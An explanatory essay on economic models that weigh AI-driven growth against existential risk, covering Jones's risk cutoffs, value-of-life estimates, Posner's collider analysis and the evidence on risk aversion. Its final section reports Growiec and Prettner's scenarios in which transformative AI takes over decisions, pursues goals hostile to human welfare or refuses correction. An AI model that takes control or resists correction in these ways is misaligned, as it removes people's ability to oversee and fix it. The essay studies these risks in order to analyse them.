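# Economic models of the tradeoff between AI-driven growth and catastrophic risk

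## What is being traded off, and how did economists price catastrophic risks before AI?

Advanced artificial intelligence could make people far richer and let them live longer, but it could also kill everyone. A few economists have built formal models that weigh these prospects to work out how large a chance of catastrophe the gains would justify, how fast to proceed, and how much to spend on making the technology safer. These models deal with existential catastrophes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. Existential risk is the chance of such an event.

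Economic models of AI risk mostly use older methods. Economists had already worked out how to value a longer life, and a judge had used their method to evaluate a particle accelerator that could conceivably destroy the Earth.

### The choice in plain terms

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, doubling every 35 years. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that advanced AI could raise the growth rate to 10%, doubling incomes every seven years, and might also bring cures for cancer and heart disease. He also assumes some probability that the same technology ends human life, and society can choose whether to use it.

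Economists evaluate such gambles using expected utility. They assign each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is, multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. The better option has the larger total. In most of these models the chooser is a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone to maximise a stated measure of welfare. Economists use the planner to find out what would be best by that measure, but governments and companies may behave quite differently.

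Suppose that the danger comes all at once, as a one-time risk p: the probability of catastrophe from a single act, such as launching a system. If extinction counts as zero, the planner should go ahead when

(1 − p) × W(with AI) > W(without AI),

where W is total welfare provided that humanity survives. The highest p that passes this test is the risk cutoff, p* = 1 − W(without AI) / W(with AI). If AI would make the future 25% better for the survivors, the cutoff is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%. If it would make the future only 5% better, the cutoff is a little under 5%. A great deal therefore hangs on how much better a fabulously rich future is than a comfortable one, and dollars are a poor guide to that, since an extra thousand dollars matters less to a rich household than to a poor one.

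The standard way to build this in is constant relative risk aversion utility, or CRRA utility:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption per person, and the constant ū sets the value of being alive, with death at zero. The curvature γ, which economists also call risk aversion, sets how fast extra consumption loses value. With γ = 1, or log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility approaches ū but never reaches it. Utility has this ceiling for any γ above 1.

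The planner also usually gives later welfare less weight. If the weight shrinks by a rate ρ each year, a constant flow of welfare that lasts forever is worth 1/ρ years of that flow, or 100 years' worth if ρ is 1% and 50 if it is 2%. Births raise the number of people whose welfare counts later and deaths reduce it, so Jones uses an effective discount rate of ρ minus the birth rate plus the death rate. In his main case, ρ minus the birth rate is 1% and the death rate is 1%, so the effective rate is 2%.

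A technology that stays dangerous for as long as people use it has a hazard rate, δ, which is the probability of catastrophe per year given survival so far. Small yearly risks accumulate. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−0.01T), which is 67% after 40 years, so the total risk is 33%. (Adding 1% for each of the 40 years gives 40%, which is too high because each year's 1% applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet.) Jones uses δ for both yearly and one-time risks, so readers of his paper have to check which he means.

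Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from staying at a given level of technology, and it accumulates over time. For example, a world that knows how to make nuclear weapons faces some of this risk every year. If the yearly risk never falls, the probability of surviving forever is zero, however small the risk. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, such as building an AI whose immediate effects nobody can foresee. Goff (2025), summarizing their work, explains that this risk ends once the technology is in place.

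State risk and transition risk affect the value of waiting differently. Each year spent at a dangerous level of technology adds state risk, but delaying a dangerous step adds no transition risk and may reduce it if researchers use the time well. Models of delay represent this reduction with a rate of safety progress, k, which is the percentage by which transition risk falls with each year of delay. If k is 10%, a 5% risk falls to about 3% after five years.

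### What a year of life is worth

To compare extinction with extra income, the planner needs a price for life in units of consumption. People regularly trade small risks of death for money, and economists can use those trades to estimate the price. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they pay $10 million, which prevents one death on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, or VSL. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, notes that US government agencies routinely use figures of about $10 million or more when they set safety policy.

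In his 2023 paper Jones turns this into a yearly figure. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, and $10 million over 40 years is $250,000 a year. He takes consumption per person in the United States as about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it. In symbols,

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) ≈ 6.

The numerator, u(c), is the utility of being alive for a year. Dividing it by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts it into dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars into years of consumption. A year of life is worth more than everything a person consumes during it because dividing by u′(c) counts every dollar of consumption as worth the same as the last one, which buys little that matters, while u(c) also includes the utility of the first dollars, which buy food and shelter.

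The figure of 6 is approximate. Jones's 2025 paper puts annual consumption at $56,000 per person and values a person's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each of 40 remaining years. The calculation also assumes that the price people put on tiny risks still holds when the risk is large and everyone shares it, which markets in small risks cannot confirm.

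As people get richer, an extra year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to extra consumption. Hall and Jones reached this conclusion in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), which tried to explain why Americans spent 5.2% of their resources on health care in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000. In their basic model, lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by the utility of a year, and people divide their income between consumption, which makes each year better, and health care, which adds years. Extra consumption in a given year has diminishing returns, but extra years do not, or not in the same way. Hall and Jones give the example of a person who already has two cars and must choose between a third car and another year of life.

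Much of this result depends on the constant ū. In most of economics, adding a constant to everyone's utility changes no decision, because only differences in utility matter. When the alternative is death, the level of utility matters too. Hall and Jones show that with the constant in place and γ above 1, the value of a year of life grows faster than consumption, and its growth rate approaches γ times that of consumption. If ū is set so that v(c) is 6 today and consumption then doubles, v(c) rises to 6.7 with γ = 1, to 13 with γ = 2, and to 25.5 with γ = 3. With γ = 2, a year of life that was worth $240,000 is then worth over $1 million, although consumption has only doubled.

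Hall and Jones projected that the optimal share of spending on health would probably pass 30% by the middle of this century. They acknowledge that this depends on medicine continuing to extend life at a reasonable price. If nobody could live past 100 even with treatment, the share would stop rising. Costly new treatments and badly designed insurance might also explain much of the American increase. Hall and Jones reply that health's share has risen in nearly every rich country, under very different payment systems. This makes a purely American explanation unlikely, but it does not prove that γ is 2 rather than 1.2. Their work matters for catastrophic risk because it implies that growth raises the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. Jones drew on this idea in "Life and Growth" (2016) to argue that richer societies may prefer to grow more slowly.

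### The physicists' numbers

Physicists had to make decisions about catastrophic risks before economists studied them. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes how scientists at Los Alamos in the 1940s checked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They found good physical reasons why it would not. Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the atomic bomb project, reportedly told an interviewer years later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly below. Kent could find no calculation that yields such a number, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up.

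A better documented case came in 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State started up a new collider for heavy atomic nuclei. The worry was that it might create a "strangelet", a lump of matter containing strange quarks. If the collider could make strangelets, and if they were stable and negatively charged, one might fuse with nearby nuclei and keep converting matter into its own kind until it had consumed the planet. Nearly all physicists thought that theory ruled this out, but two groups looked for evidence that did not rest on theory alone. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate. One of the groups, at CERN, the European physics laboratory, used the evidence from stars to derive an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance of a fast catastrophe over the collider's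 ten-year life, and called this limit safe and stringent.

Kent multiplied the limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it obvious that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. On ordinary assumptions about risk aversion, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number. He then looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which do not tolerate a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that might kill about five people. Applied to all of humanity, the same standard would require a yearly risk far below 1 in 10^15. The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the population.

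That reply has some merit. Kent himself stresses that the 2 in 100 million was an upper bound, not an estimate. The evidence was equally consistent with a risk of exactly zero, so the bound is a strange number to use in calculating an average. But the group had presented the bound as reassuring in itself, so it seems right to test it as Kent does, by asking whether one would go ahead if the true risk equaled the bound.

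Kent's calculations also differ from those of the later AI models because his principles allow human extinction to be worse than the same number of deaths spread across many accidents. In Jones's model, a 10% chance of human extinction is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view could lead to more cautious cutoffs.

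Kent's critics also complained that he counted the costs of the experiment but left out its benefits, and he partly accepted this. The next author to write about the collider included the benefits.

### Posner's collider

*Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), by Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor with an interest in economics, covers asteroid strikes, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and strangelets. It recommends cost-benefit analysis for all of them, even where the probabilities are little better than guesses. Posner analysed each risk separately. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argued, in work that the American Economic Association has summarised, that this approach can go wrong when several catastrophes threaten together. *The Big One*, a long review by the legal scholar Parson (2007), examines Posner's figures.

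Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year and its total cost at $1.7 billion. With future sums discounted at 3% a year, the project had a net benefit of about $400 million over ten years, before counting the risk of catastrophe. To estimate the cost of human extinction, he doubled the 6 billion people then alive to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. He assumed a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, a figure between the physicists' estimates, so the expected loss was $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the collider's life. Subtracting this loss gives the project a net cost of about $100 million, so on these figures the collider should never have run.

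Parson shows how easily different assumptions can reverse the result. Replacing Posner's probability with the CERN group's limit cuts the expected loss from $500 million to $10 million, and using the smallest limit from the Brookhaven assessment cuts it to $10,000. A more usual value of life would instead raise Posner's figure by a factor of 40 to 100, to between $20 billion and $50 billion. None of these choices is unreasonable. If the benefits were $200 million a year rather than $250 million, the collider would fail the test even with no risk from strangelets. Posner himself suspected that the true benefits were close to zero.

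Posner's $50,000 per life is about a hundredth of the usual figure. He made the cut for any risk of death below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore chances so small. Parson finds none of his arguments for it persuasive. At $5 million a life, a person should pay 50 cents to escape a 1-in-10-million risk. That sum already reflects how small the risk is, and Posner's cut reduces it to half a cent. Researchers could not have observed people making choices over such small sums, so the evidence on how people value risk doesn't support a special low price. The cut also has an awkward consequence elsewhere in the book, where Posner considers a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, a quarter of humanity, with a yearly probability of 1 in 250,000. Because this risk is above one in a million, he values each life at $2 million. The total is $3 quadrillion, five times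 his figure for the death of everyone.

Harvard's particle physicists unanimously rejected Posner's calculation when The Harvard Crimson asked them about it in February 2005. One of them, Gary Feldman, pointed out that weighing risks against benefits helps only when the risk is above zero, and he did not think this one was.

Asteroids suited the method better because astronomers can count them and past impacts have left craters. Posner divided society's annual spending on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, to find the yearly probability that would justify the spending. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids. Since the smaller asteroid would cause a $3 quadrillion loss, a yearly chance of about 1 in 800 million would justify that spending, and the estimated chance was some three thousand times higher. Parson agrees that more spending was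 justified but warns that the rule ignores what extra money can achieve, since nothing should be spent on a risk that can't be reduced, however terrible it is.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Posner doubled the death toll as a token allowance for future generations. Someone with a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, would not double it. Kent included far more future lives. If 10 billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, its destruction today would mean the loss of 10^17 lives.

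Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, used this kind of reasoning to estimate cost-effectiveness. He argued that preventing events that could end humanity could have a high expected value, even though they may be very improbable, because it protects all future human lives. His worked example was a hypothetical plan against asteroids large enough to cause extinction, which Newberry later built on in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects?*. Kent's figures show why this approach gives such large answers. He cites a chance of about 1 in 100 million a year that an asteroid 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth. If the impact killed all 6 billion people alive when he wrote, that would mean 60 expected deaths a year. If the loss is instead counted as 10^17 future lives, the figure is a billion a year.

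The two calculations use the same astronomy and differ only in what is assumed about how long humanity would otherwise last and how many people there would be. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden point out that arguments like Matheny's also assume that the world eventually recovers from any catastrophe short of extinction. They argue that in standard population models smaller disasters also have permanent effects, so extinction loses much of its special status.

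Parson concluded that Posner's calculations make a fair case for paying more attention to extreme risks but are much less useful for deciding what to do, and the same applies to much of this early work. He thought the collider numbers were so easy to adjust that people would choose them to fit a decision they had already made on other grounds, such as how much they valued scientific exploration relative to restraint. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, later made catastrophes of unknown probability a subject in their own right.

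### What AI changes

Posner considered the risk that superintelligent machines would attack or enslave people, but he set it aside because he thought it was still decades of scientific progress away.

The potential gains and the risks from AI are both larger than those in his book. An asteroid strike has no benefits, and the collider offered at most a few hundred million dollars a year and some knowledge of physics. AI as Jones models it could multiply everyone's income and perhaps lengthen their lives. Jones (2025) also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. At a 5% risk, it doesn't matter whether the value placed on a human life falls by 99% when the risk of death is below one in a million. But the calculation still needs a probability that nobody has measured, and Jones describes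 the hazard rates in his own first model, 1% and 2% a year, as "completely made up".

Unlike with the collider, the benefit and the danger of AI are also linked. Jones observes that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same scenarios where it could raise living standards enormously. An AI that can do the work of the best scientists may cure diseases but may also escape human control, while one that only drafts emails will do neither.

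Doubt about whether AI will ever become so powerful lowers the expected gains and the extinction risk by the same factor. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that it will, and a 10% risk of extinction if it does. The overall risk is then 2%, but the great gains also come only in that 20% of cases. If AI makes no difference in the other 80%, the decision is the same as for someone certain that powerful AI is coming. Doubt favours going ahead only to the extent that weaker AI would do some good without the danger.

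## How much extinction risk would a planner accept for faster consumption growth?

Suppose powerful AI makes everyone richer but doesn't cure diseases or lengthen lives. In *The AI Dilemma* (the journal version of the 2023 paper), Jones (2024) uses two models to work out what chance of extinction the extra consumption would justify. In one, the planner chooses how long to run a technology that is dangerous for as long as it runs. In the other, all the danger comes at launch, and the planner chooses only whether to launch.

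### Choosing how long to run AI

Society uses AI for T years. Consumption per person starts at c₀ and grows at a rate g, reaching c₀e^(gT), while the chance that humanity survives falls to e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive immediately, after which the survivors consume the same amount every year forever. T is therefore more like a dose than a stretch of history. The planner chooses it to maximise

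e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Population and the discount rate would multiply this whole expression, so they have no effect on the choice.

An extra year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g × u′(c) × c to utility. It also brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c) on average. The planner continues while the gain exceeds the cost and stops when the two are equal. Dividing both by u′(c) × c gives the stopping rule:

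v(c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, which is about 6 years of consumption today, and the right side is the growth AI produces per unit of extinction risk.

Jones chose growth of 10% a year as a generous figure. With a hazard rate of 1%, g/δ is 10. The expected loss from the first year of AI is then worth 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6) and the gain is worth 10%, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, v(c) rises, and the planner stops when it reaches 10. The curvature γ determines how soon that happens. In this table, c = 1 stands for today's consumption.

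| γ | v(c) | Consumption when v(c) = 10 | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

A planner with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction for an increase in consumption of about 54-fold. That is three times the increase in American income per person since 1870, which was about 18-fold. With γ = 2, the planner would stop AI-driven growth once consumption had risen 57%, a gain that ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver in about 23 years.

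At a 2% hazard rate, g/δ is only 5, and a planner with γ of 1 or more doesn't use AI at all. Jones sets v(c) to 6 at today's consumption for every curve, which is already above 5, and v(c) rises with consumption when γ is at least 1. The expected loss from the first year of AI would be 12% of a year's consumption, and the gain only 10%. The break-even hazard rate is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7%. With the value of 4.5 from his 2025 paper, it would be 2.2%. A planner with log utility would then run AI for five years at a 2% hazard rate, accepting a total extinction risk of nearly 10%.

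The 33% figure is also fragile, because the planner would lose little expected utility by stopping much earlier. With log utility, 40 years of AI raises expected utility from 6 to 6.70, a gain of about 12%, but 20 years already raises it to 6.55. Stopping at year 20 would secure more than three-quarters of the gain, with consumption seven times as high as today's and a total risk of 18%. A planner who was slightly more cautious, or slightly unsure of the inputs, would have good reason to stop long before year 40.

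A planner with log utility accepts more total risk when AI is safer, because the planner then runs AI for longer. At an annual hazard rate of 0.5%, the planner runs AI for 140 years, which raises consumption a million-fold and carries a 50% chance of extinction. As the hazard rate approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63%. Under the same formula with γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4% at any hazard rate. With γ = 3, the maximum is about 3%.

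### Launching once

The first model compares AI with a world where consumption never grows. The second is more realistic, because consumption grows by 2% a year even without AI. With AI it grows by 10% a year, but launching the AI brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. AI doesn't change the death rate from other causes, so the effective discount rate, written r below, is 2% in both cases.

For γ above 1, and again with today's consumption set at 1, the total discounted welfare of a world growing at rate g is

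U(g) = ū/r − 1 / [(γ − 1) × (r + (γ − 1)g)].

The first term is the utility people would have if they were at the utility ceiling from the start. The second is the utility they lose by starting below it, which shrinks as growth rises. With γ = 2, the ceiling ū is 7, and the formula becomes 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g). Ordinary growth of 2% gives 350 − 25 = 325, and growth of 10% gives 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The risk cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

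Jones also considers a singularity, which in this model means that consumption becomes infinite on the day of the launch. The second term of the formula then disappears. His cutoffs are:

| γ | 10% growth | Immediate singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The most striking number is the 7.1%, since it means that a planner with γ = 2 would turn down infinite wealth for everyone if it came with an 8% risk of extinction. For a singularity, the cutoff simplifies to

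p* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r),

where v is today's value of a year of life and g₀ is growth without AI. With γ = 2 this is 1/(1 + 6) × 1/(1 + 1), or 1/7 × 1/2, which is 1/14.

Utility today is 6 and its ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption can add only a seventh of all the welfare at stake. After discounting, ordinary growth would have delivered half of that seventh anyway. The singularity therefore adds only a fourteenth, and the planner would reject it if the extinction risk exceeded 1 in 14. With γ = 3, infinite consumption can add 1/13 of the total and the singularity accounts for 1/3 of that gain, which gives the 2.6% cutoff. A lower discount rate would reduce both cutoffs, because the gains from ordinary growth would count for more.

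A planner with γ = 2 therefore gains little by moving from fast growth to infinite growth, because growth of 10% a year already brings 16.7 of the 25 units of welfare that a singularity would add. In *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (Stanford GSB Insights, 2024), an article for general readers, Jones says that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity", since everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates. This is roughly right for γ = 2, but with γ close to 1 the cutoffs are 35% for 10% growth and 93% for a singularity, so a singularity is much better.

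When γ is 1 or lower, utility has no ceiling, so a planner offered infinite consumption would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a point in favour of γ above 1, the range that much of economics already uses. Most people would probably agree with him about infinite consumption, but that reaction is weak evidence about whether γ is 1 or 2 over the incomes people might actually reach.

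### What the price of safety implies about γ

For a γ of 1.5, which lies between the values in Jones's tables, his formula gives a cutoff of 10% for fast growth and 17% for a singularity. The cutoff changes fastest when γ is between 1 and 1.5, and unfortunately much of the evidence points to values around there.

One way to test γ is to look at how the price people put on their own safety changes with income. Economists measure this with an income elasticity, the percentage by which the value of life rises when income rises by 1%. In dollars, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1%, u(c) rises by 1/v percent and u′(c) falls by γ percent, so the elasticity is

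γ + 1/v.

When v is 6, the elasticity of the value of life with respect to consumption is 1.17 for log utility, 2.17 for γ = 2 and 3.17 for γ = 3. In all three cases, people who become 10% richer should raise what they pay for safety by more than 10%.

Most American studies find a much smaller increase. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, report that US regulators typically assume an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.6, and that substantial research supports this range. γ would have to be between about 0.2 and 0.4 to produce these elasticities. Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, had already pointed out that elasticities this low conflict with studies of financial markets, which put risk aversion above 1 and often much higher. Risk aversion that high implies equally high elasticities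 for the value of life, yet studies of jobs and products find 0.5 to 0.6. Kaplow adds that even a γ below 1 is hard to reconcile with these findings.

Taken at face value, the American estimates would make the planner extremely reckless. With γ at a third, utility has no ceiling and a year of life loses value relative to consumption as people get richer. In the first model, even at a hazard rate of 2%, the planner would never stop running AI, because the survivors' utility would grow faster than the chance of survival shrank towards zero. Few people would follow this advice, so either the elasticities or the utility function is wrong for this purpose.

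There are good reasons to doubt the elasticities. Many of the studies behind them compare the wages of American workers in safer and more dangerous jobs, and Hammitt and Robinson show what the results would imply for sub-Saharan Africa. A value of $6.3 million per statistical life means that an average American earning $46,000 would pay $630, or 1.4% of a year's income, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Average income in sub-Saharan Africa was about $1,900. With an elasticity of 0.47, the average person there would pay about $140 for the same protection, or 7% of a year's income. That seems unlikely for people who struggle to afford food and basic health care and could buy much more safety for the money in other ways.

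For comparisons between countries, analysts often use an elasticity of 1, which would lower the payment to $26. Hammitt and Robinson report that comparisons between countries and research on how the value of life rises with long-run economic growth support elasticities above 1. The long-run evidence seems the most relevant to AI, which would make a whole society richer over time. A comparison of rich and poor workers at one moment also reflects differences in their jobs and attitudes to risk.

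But high elasticities also produce strange results. At 2.17, the figure implied by γ = 2, the African payment would be about 60 cents, and a whole life would be worth about $6,000, or three years' income. Hammitt and Robinson warn that with elasticities above 1, the estimated value of a poor person's life can fall below what that person can expect to earn or consume, which contradicts theory, and they recommend setting a floor. They found no studies from countries the World Bank classed as low-income. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, still found that many nations lacked accurate measures.

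An elasticity of exactly 1 means that a year of life is always worth the same number of years' income, whether a person is rich or poor. Overcoming Bias' *Risk-Aversion Sets Life Value* describes a person with these preferences, whose utility is a fixed power of income. If a year of life is worth 6 years' income, the power is 1/6 and γ is 5/6. For a planner with the same preferences, v(c) never rises, so if the first year of AI is worth its risk, every later year is too, and the planner never has a reason to stop partway. An elasticity of 1.5 would instead imply a γ of about 1.3, and the planner would stop. The evidence from safety prices therefore doesn't settle even whether utility has a ceiling.

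### What work and saving imply about γ

Economists have also estimated γ from how much people work. A higher wage makes an hour of work more rewarding, but it also makes people richer, so they need the extra money less. If γ were large, the second effect would dominate, and people would cut their hours sharply when wages rose. Raj Chetty used this reasoning in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006). The responses that labour economists had measured suggested a γ of about 1 or slightly less. For γ to be above 2, people would have had to cut their hours by more than the studies found.

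Studies of saving give different estimates of γ. Higher interest rates give people a reason to spend less now and more later, but people with a high γ respond little because they strongly prefer steady spending. Robert Hall found in 1988 that American consumers hardly responded to interest rates, which implies a γ far above 2. Fatih Guvenen argued in 2006 that wealthy people who own shares respond much more than everyone else, so a γ based on the wealthy would be lower than one based on the typical household.

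These estimates conflict partly because γ has to describe several different things. In CRRA utility, it sets both how averse people are to gambling with their income and how willing they are to shift spending from one year to another. In the AI models, it also determines how much better an immensely rich life is than an ordinary one, relative to being dead. People could be very reluctant to vary their spending from year to year and still think that a 50-fold rise in income would transform their lives. Some utility functions separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time, but the main AI models don't use them.

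harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts measured values at around 1.5, without citing a study, and adds a practical argument for caution. Investors who choose their bets as if they had log utility end up with very risky portfolios, possibly because the method punishes any error in the probabilities. Since nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, this seems a fair reason to choose a cutoff below the one that log utility recommends. It is an argument about how to act on poor information, though, and it doesn't show that people's utility is more curved.

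The estimates from work and from long-run safety prices are compatible with a γ from a little below 1 to about 1.5. For fast growth, that range gives cutoffs from 10% to more than a third. The very low cutoffs in Jones's tables depend on a γ of 2 or 3, which is possible and which the evidence from saving supports.

### Can today's choices tell us about a world 50 times richer?

All of these studies are based on small choices people make at familiar incomes. The models use the results to compare a world in which everyone is 50 times richer, or infinitely rich, to one with no people. No one has made a choice like that, and two utility curves that are almost identical near today's income can differ greatly at 50 times that income.

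The same curves can fail badly when extended to lower consumption. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1 reaches zero when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Below that level, the formula implies that life is worse than death. With γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. A large share of the world's people live on less, and they go to great lengths to stay alive. Log utility does better, since its threshold is about $100 a year. Because the γ = 2 and γ = 3 curves give the wrong answer for people this poor, it's hard to trust them for people 50 times richer than Americans.

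The Big Questions' *The Value of Life* (2020) gives a more extreme example of the same problem. In its calculation, whether a life is worth $10 million or $100 million depends on whether death is as bad as living on 10^(−82) dollars or on 10^(−864) dollars. Nobody can picture the difference, but Jones doesn't have to, because he starts from the observed price of life and uses the formula to calculate which level of consumption is as bad as death. This makes his starting point sound, but he still has to assume the shape of the utility curve everywhere else.

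New goods also make it hard to tell whether utility has a ceiling not far above the present level. Such a ceiling would be easy to believe in if growth only meant having more of what people already own, but much of the growth since 1870 has come from things that nobody could buy then at any price, such as antibiotics and air travel. Someone who fitted a utility curve to the choices of rich families in 1870 might have concluded that they had little left to gain. The same inference could be even more wrong today if AI invents experiences that nobody can yet imagine.

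Defenders of the models can reply that statisticians already try to count new goods as part of real consumption, so the curves reflect some of their value. They can also ask how far the objector thinks AI would raise the ceiling on utility. If γ is 2, a modest increase in the ceiling from 7 to 8 would raise the cutoff for accepting extinction risk in exchange for a singularity substantially, from 7% to 19%. The ceiling would have to be 9.75 to justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. A year in the new world would then be worth over 60% more than a year of an average American life today, with both measured against being dead.

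This way of putting it seems more useful than arguing about γ. Some people would say that a year in such a world could easily be worth 60% more. Others already have a good life, with friends and work they enjoy, and can't think of anything money could buy that would make it 60% better. Neither side has evidence, because nobody has lived in such a world. For a planner with γ = 2, though, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to launch, because they propose to risk what everybody already has.

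### Growiec and Prettner's AI takeover scenarios

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same kind of utility function but look more closely at how the catastrophe might happen. They consider transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people can, and they divide the path to disaster into four steps. With probability p₁ such an AI arrives. With probability p₂ it takes over the important decisions. With probability p₃ its goals are then in conflict with human welfare. If they are not, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI won't accept correction when its goals turn out later to be flawed. The chance of doom is

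p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each of the four probabilities is 50%, the total is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner show that this formula can produce all the guesses attributed to prominent researchers and executives, which range from below 0.01% to above 95%. They stress that the values of p₁ to p₄ are only illustrations. Two people can agree on the total but disagree about the steps, which matters because the steps determine how much growth the world gets if it survives.

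In their view, very fast growth and AI takeover go together. As long as people have to approve important decisions, their slowness keeps growth at 1.75% a year. Once AI makes the decisions, growth could reach 20% to 30%, in line with the historical growth of computing power. They describe several ways this could go wrong. The AI might not care about people at all, or it might maximise a measure of human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water, or includes something lethal. The rapid growth might also have side effects that slowly build up, or the AI might stop working after people depend on it completely.

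Growiec and Prettner calculate how much extinction risk a planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, without predicting which outcome will happen. In their main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30%. The planner would then accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives this as 0.0028%, which is a slip.) The planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. The two limits are equivalent because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of total welfare.

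The planner's answers are similar when the danger is delayed or grows over time. If there is a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would accept up to a further 1.2% chance that an AI that resists correction kills everyone 50 years later. If the hazard rate instead rises steadily with the logarithm of consumption and nothing is done to reduce it, the planner never goes ahead. If the hazard rate rises but then levels off, the planner would accept a level of up to about 0.009% a year.

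The 0.28% cutoff is far stricter than any in Jones's tables, although his formula gives 10% at the same γ for much slower growth. The main reason is that Growiec and Prettner's model places a much higher value on life. It sets utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. If they measure consumption in dollars, subsistence is one dollar a year. With the zero point this low, almost all utility comes from being alive, and a year of life is worth far more than the consumption in it. The last column of this table shows the cutoffs their model would give if a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption, as in Jones's work.

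| γ | Value of a year of life implied by Growiec and Prettner, in years of consumption | Their cutoff | Cutoff if that value were 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At American consumption levels, 430 years of consumption is about $17 million for a year of life, compared with the usual estimate of $250,000. Most of the caution behind the 0.28% therefore comes from a value of life that nobody has observed, and it would be wrong to quote the figure as what a γ of 1.5 implies. A planner might still value humanity's survival at far more than the sum of what individuals pay for their own safety. One reason, which Growiec and Prettner mention, is that others can carry on and have children when one person dies, but nobody can after extinction. Valuing survival that highly would have to be an explicit judgement about extinction,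 though, and here the high value comes from the choice of a subsistence level.

Because of the same high value, their planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, even with log utility. This is partly because growth of 30% a year would soon make the remaining eighth larger than everything people consume now.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge several limits. They take a constant growth rate after the takeover as given, so they can't work out how fast the economy should grow. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the danger. They also assume that the parameter describing how a person spreads spending over time also describes humanity's willingness to risk extinction, and they call this uncharted territory. Finally, they think a few political leaders and company heads, rather than a benevolent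 planner, will probably make the real decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks.

The calculations also compare takeover with a poor alternative. They assume that growth without a takeover is always 1.75%, although the scenarios as described allow for powerful AI that stays under human control and speeds up growth somewhat. If AI under human control could deliver 5% growth a year without the extinction risk, the highest acceptable risk for moving to 30% growth would fall from 16% to about 10%, with γ at 1.5 and a year of life worth 6 years of consumption.

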